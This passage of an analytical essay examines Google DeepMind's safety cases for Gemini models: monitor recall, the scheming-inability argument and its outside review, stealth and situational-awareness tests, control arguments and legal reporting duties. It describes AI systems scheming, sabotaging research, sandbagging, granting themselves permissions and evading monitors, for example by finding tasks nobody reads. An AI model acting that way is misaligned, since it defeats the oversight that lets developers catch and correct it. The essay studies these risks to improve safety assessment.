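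If Google withdrew the model after the first confirmed attempt, the monitor would protect Google better than those totals suggest. The chance of missing the first attempt is about 11 per cent, and of missing the first two about 1 per cent. On average, 0.12 attempts would succeed before one was caught. But if reviewers wrongly dismissed 30 per cent of genuine alerts, the chance of missing the first attempt would rise to about 38 per cent.

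These figures assume that each attempt has the same chance of being caught and that someone responds before the harm is done. A model that could identify which tasks went unread could avoid detection much more often. Even if both assumptions hold, a monitor gives far more assurance against sabotage that takes many steps than against a single act that does all the damage. The decision to deploy therefore depends partly on how much harm one missed action could do.

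### The argument that Gemini could not scheme

In 2025, Google DeepMind's researchers avoided these questions by arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm through scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both basic situational awareness and the stealth of a highly skilled person.
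2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.
3. Therefore, it could not cause severe harm by scheming.

Google DeepMind supported the second premise with tests. In one stealth test, the model works in customer support and has to resolve as many tickets as possible, while a separate system occasionally checks whether it is following the rules. In one test of situational awareness, a setting limits the model's answers to less than the length the task requires. The model can succeed only by noticing the limit and changing its own settings.

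Google DeepMind used the same reasoning for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. The company had no explicit criteria for accepting misalignment risk at the time, and it considered the model acceptable because the model had reached none of the CCLs. Outside testers also found that the model was unlikely to be able to cause catastrophe on its own by sabotaging AI research inside the company.

The Gemini 3 Pro report contains evidence relevant to monitoring in an addendum on the model's written reasoning. An automated check rated 99.98 per cent of transcripts as comprehensible and 99.85 per cent as informative about the model's output. Training penalised long reasoning, but with minor exceptions the other rewards did not depend on the reasoning. Google DeepMind concluded that the reasoning was accurate in practice for tasks that required it.

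Those percentages suggest that a monitor would have had readable text to check, but they don't measure its recall. The later experiments on medical diagnosis also suggest that Google DeepMind was too confident in its conclusion.

### The outside review

The inability argument received a detailed outside review in April 2026. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) reports that six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They tried to show that the model was not safe to deploy, because people who write a safety case tend to look for evidence that supports it.

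They found it unclear whether "internal deployment" meant deployment to a limited group at Google DeepMind or to all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Android, Chrome and Search. The researchers also hadn't specified which tools the model would have or how people would oversee it. This objection is valid and the most damaging one, because nobody can judge whether an agent could get past its overseers without knowing what it has access to and who checks its work.

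The researchers had not defined "severe harm" either, so the reviewers used their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. In its 2025 safety paper, Google DeepMind had written that society should decide what counts as severe. It is reasonable for society to have the final say, but a company still needs a working definition before it can claim that a model won't cause such harm.

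Barrett and colleagues challenged the first premise with two accidents. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the British economy alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after it installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. In both accidents, one bad change got through ordinary controls without any stealth and reached a system where it could do enormous damage.

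Knight Capital is a weak counterexample, because its loss was less than half the reviewers' threshold for severe harm. The CrowdStrike outage meets the threshold, but it was an accident, whereas a saboteur has to choose a fault that will get through review and avoid arousing suspicion. That takes some stealth, but the CrowdStrike case makes it hard to believe that it always takes the stealth of a highly skilled person. The objection therefore succeeds against the premise as Google DeepMind stated it, though a weaker premise requiring only some stealth could survive.

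The evidence that ordinary oversight stops everyone but the most skilled people was also thin. According to Barrett and colleagues, it was a short paragraph about how companies have historically managed their employees. They add that AI systems work faster than people, can produce more than anyone could review, and may all make the same mistake at once. Research on tired and overtrusting reviewers supports their argument.

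On the second premise, the reviewers thought the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro performed poorly on those tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use. They also objected that Google DeepMind had not proved that the model wasn't underperforming on purpose. No set of tests could prove this, so that standard is too strict. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind did run automated checks and read transcripts by hand. It found cases where the model recognised an artificial environment, but none where it deliberately did badly.

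Some of the reviewers' other complaints are less important, such as the many departures they listed from Claims Argument Evidence, a framework for structuring safety cases. They also judged the argument as support for a deployment decision, although they couldn't tell whether the researchers had written it for that purpose or as research.

The stricter standard seems fair because Google DeepMind later used the argument to help explain why a release was acceptable. The company relied on it to conclude that Gemini 3 Pro's occasional deception was very unlikely to cause severe harm.

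Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft. The reviewers praised it for publishing an unusually explicit argument and sharing the tests, and they attributed the gaps to the state of the field more than to the company. The praise is deserved, because outsiders can check an argument's premises only if the developer publishes it.

### When a model passes the tests

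Once a model has both situational awareness and stealth, the inability argument no longer holds, and Google needs another reason to consider the model safe. The model isn't necessarily dangerous, since it may not try to cause harm. If a model gains only situational awareness, the argument still holds but depends entirely on the stealth tests.

Barrett and colleagues point out that developers are working on many of the abilities involved. Agents are more useful when they understand their own settings and can predict what people know and expect. Developers should therefore specify what observation would mean the argument no longer holds. Version 3.1 of the framework partly does this by attaching consequences to the stealth level, although that level has no alert threshold to give early warning.

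In a December 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Rohin Shah, who heads Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team, said that "control style arguments" would probably become the company's way of arguing, in the medium term, that Gemini was safe from misalignment in internal use. A control argument is a case that monitors and other safeguards would stop even a misaligned model. Shah credited Redwood Research with much of the thinking about how to evaluate such safeguards.

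The change is smaller than it seems, because a model needs stealth only if it is being monitored. The reviewers also noticed this and were unsure whether the 2025 case was about inability or control. Evidence on how well people and monitors oversee agents was relevant from the start, and it becomes more important once the model can get past basic oversight.

A speaker in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* describes how one team used monitoring evidence. The team identified nine pathways that could lead to a severe loss of control, each centred on a key first action by the model. It then made a few dozen small claims, for example that a certain monitor should intervene in a certain situation. For each pathway, it wrote a couple of pages on how the evidence fitted together.

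This format would suit Google's decision. For the agent that maintains access controls, one pathway might begin with it giving itself permission to read another team's files. Google would have to show that the monitor reads that agent's work, that it detects unauthorised permission changes, and that someone can reverse the change before the agent copies anything. It would be useful evidence if the monitor caught all of 300 varied test cases of this kind. Recall averaged over all kinds of misbehaviour would prove little about this pathway.

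Google would also have to decide how long the case remained valid. Shah's median estimate was that monitoring written reasoning would remain useful for about four or five years. The UK AI Security Institute later found that models are becoming harder to monitor, in some respects faster than expected, which is a reason to renew the evidence much sooner than that.

The judgement that a model is very unlikely to misbehave can become outdated even faster. Shah told Wiblin that abilities tend to improve fairly smoothly, whereas small changes in post-training can greatly alter a model's tendencies. A developer whose safety case depends on good tendencies therefore has to test for them before each deployment. Under the framework, an update that made a model less trustworthy but no more capable would not require a new capability assessment, so only the periodic risk assessments might catch it.

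### The assessment of Gemini 4 Argon

Besides testing whether Gemini 4 Argon had the dangerous abilities, Google DeepMind made a holistic assessment of loss-of-control risks. This assessment takes up 11 pages of its October 2026 report, which also assesses AI research risks and alignment.

That range of evidence is consistent with a company preparing for a time when it can no longer rely on its models being unable to cause harm. The loss-of-control assessment also sets out its scope and spends about three pages on its key assumptions. Barrett and colleagues had criticised the 2025 argument for leaving such things unstated, though Google DeepMind may have added them for other reasons.

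If an assessment like this relies on monitoring, it must assume that the monitor reads the agents with the most access, that their reasoning remains informative and that reviewers act on the alerts. If it relies on alignment, it must assume that the model behaves in ordinary use as it did in tests. The section headings don't show how Google DeepMind weighed the two or whether Argon had reached the stealth level.

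Google released Argon in stages. On 1 October, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that it was going first to a select group of trusted cyber defenders. Google published a post on the model's safety, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), on 13 October.

The framework allows Google to treat a small, private deployment as less risky than a large public one. This works well for misuse, because Google can check who the users are, but it is less convincing for misalignment. Kovacs reports that Argon found a critical vulnerability in software used by hospitals worldwide. An agent doing such work for a few trusted people could do more damage than one answering questions for millions.

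### Who can stop a deployment

In the three-sentence governance section of version 3.1, Google states that it has clearly allocated responsibilities across the organisation and that legal, compliance and safety reviews have procedures for escalating problems. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the section for omitting who makes which decisions, who can block a deployment and what happens when internal teams disagree.

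Those details matter most when the evidence is ambiguous. If the safety team considered a recall of 80 per cent too low and the product team considered it high enough, the outcome would depend on who had the authority to decide. The same critique calls the stealth level "notably vague" and argues that it may be the most important of the new levels to get right. It still describes version 3.1 as an improvement, mainly because Google now has to act on some risks before they become severe.

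Outsiders also can't easily assess the testing. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google DeepMind refers to the organisations that tested for deception and research sabotage only as "third party evaluator(s)", so readers can't check their experience, their independence or how much access they had. Google DeepMind partly addresses this by saying that it chose the groups for their expertise and that they designed their own methods. It also published their unflattering finding about deception, which suggests it wasn't trying to hide bad news. But it could have named the testers without revealing anything dangerous.

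The critique compares Google unfavourably with Anthropic, which has promised to seek outside review of its risk reports under certain conditions. Google promises to involve outsiders only as needed. An outside reviewer might well have caught the undefined terms in the inability argument before Google DeepMind relied on it.

Shah told Wiblin that a company should not bind itself to particular safety measures, because research keeps changing which ones seem best. He gave the example of training models on more writing about AI alignment, which was once a popular idea. Many researchers now favour removing such text, partly because it could teach a misaligned model about the safeguards it will face. A company that had committed to the original idea would now be making its models less safe.

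This is a good reason not to promise a particular monitoring technique, but a much weaker reason not to promise to publish a monitor's recall or to name the person who can refuse a deployment, because Google could do both and still adopt a better method. Shah would rather see more expert oversight of companies than more commitments from them. But experts need information to oversee a company, and regular figures on how well the monitors work would be a sensible start.

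He also thinks people put too much emphasis on testing before release, except for tests of harmful tendencies. Google DeepMind tests for present-day harms, such as incitement to violence, before every launch, and he said it won't launch a model if the results are bad enough. That is at least some evidence that safety results can stop a release. He added that filters outside the model are much easier to update than the model. A monitor has the same advantage, since Google can improve it after release without retraining the agent.

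### What the law requires

Google's voluntary rules now operate alongside legal ones. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must cover catastrophic risks from a developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also describe the internal governance that ensures the developer follows its own procedures. Google's three sentences on governance address that subject.

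SB 53 also requires developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. These duties go further than the framework, in which Google aims to inform governments only about certain models that have reached a CCL. The public may never see the summaries on internal use, because they go to officials.

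Google has signed the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which is a recognised way for a developer to show that it complies with the AI Act. The code requires signatories to assess risks including loss of control, and to send the EU's AI Office a safety report on each of the most capable models they put on the market. It also normally calls for independent outside evaluation. The code covers risks that arise during development, but the reporting duty begins when a model is released in Europe, so it is less clear that the code would cover a model Google used only internally.

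METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a company might write a fuller framework. It has separate headings for independent external assessors, the contents of reports on each model, and who is responsible for which risks. Anthropic and OpenAI have published separate documents to meet their obligations under the two regimes, but Google appears to rely on its Frontier Safety Framework. The gaps in that framework's governance section therefore matter more, because regulators may be reading the same three sentences as the public.

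Neither regime sets a minimum recall for monitors. Both use the term "loss of control", but Apollo Research points out that policymakers have no shared, usable understanding of what it means. Two developers could therefore observe the same behaviour in their agents and disagree about whether to report it.

SB 53 is more specific about deception. A developer must report a model that deceives it to subvert its controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The deadline is 15 days after the developer discovers the incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Because only discovered incidents have to be reported, a company that monitors its agents closely will probably have more to report than one that doesn't. Regulators who treated a high number of reports as a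 sign of bad safety would discourage the monitoring that produced them.
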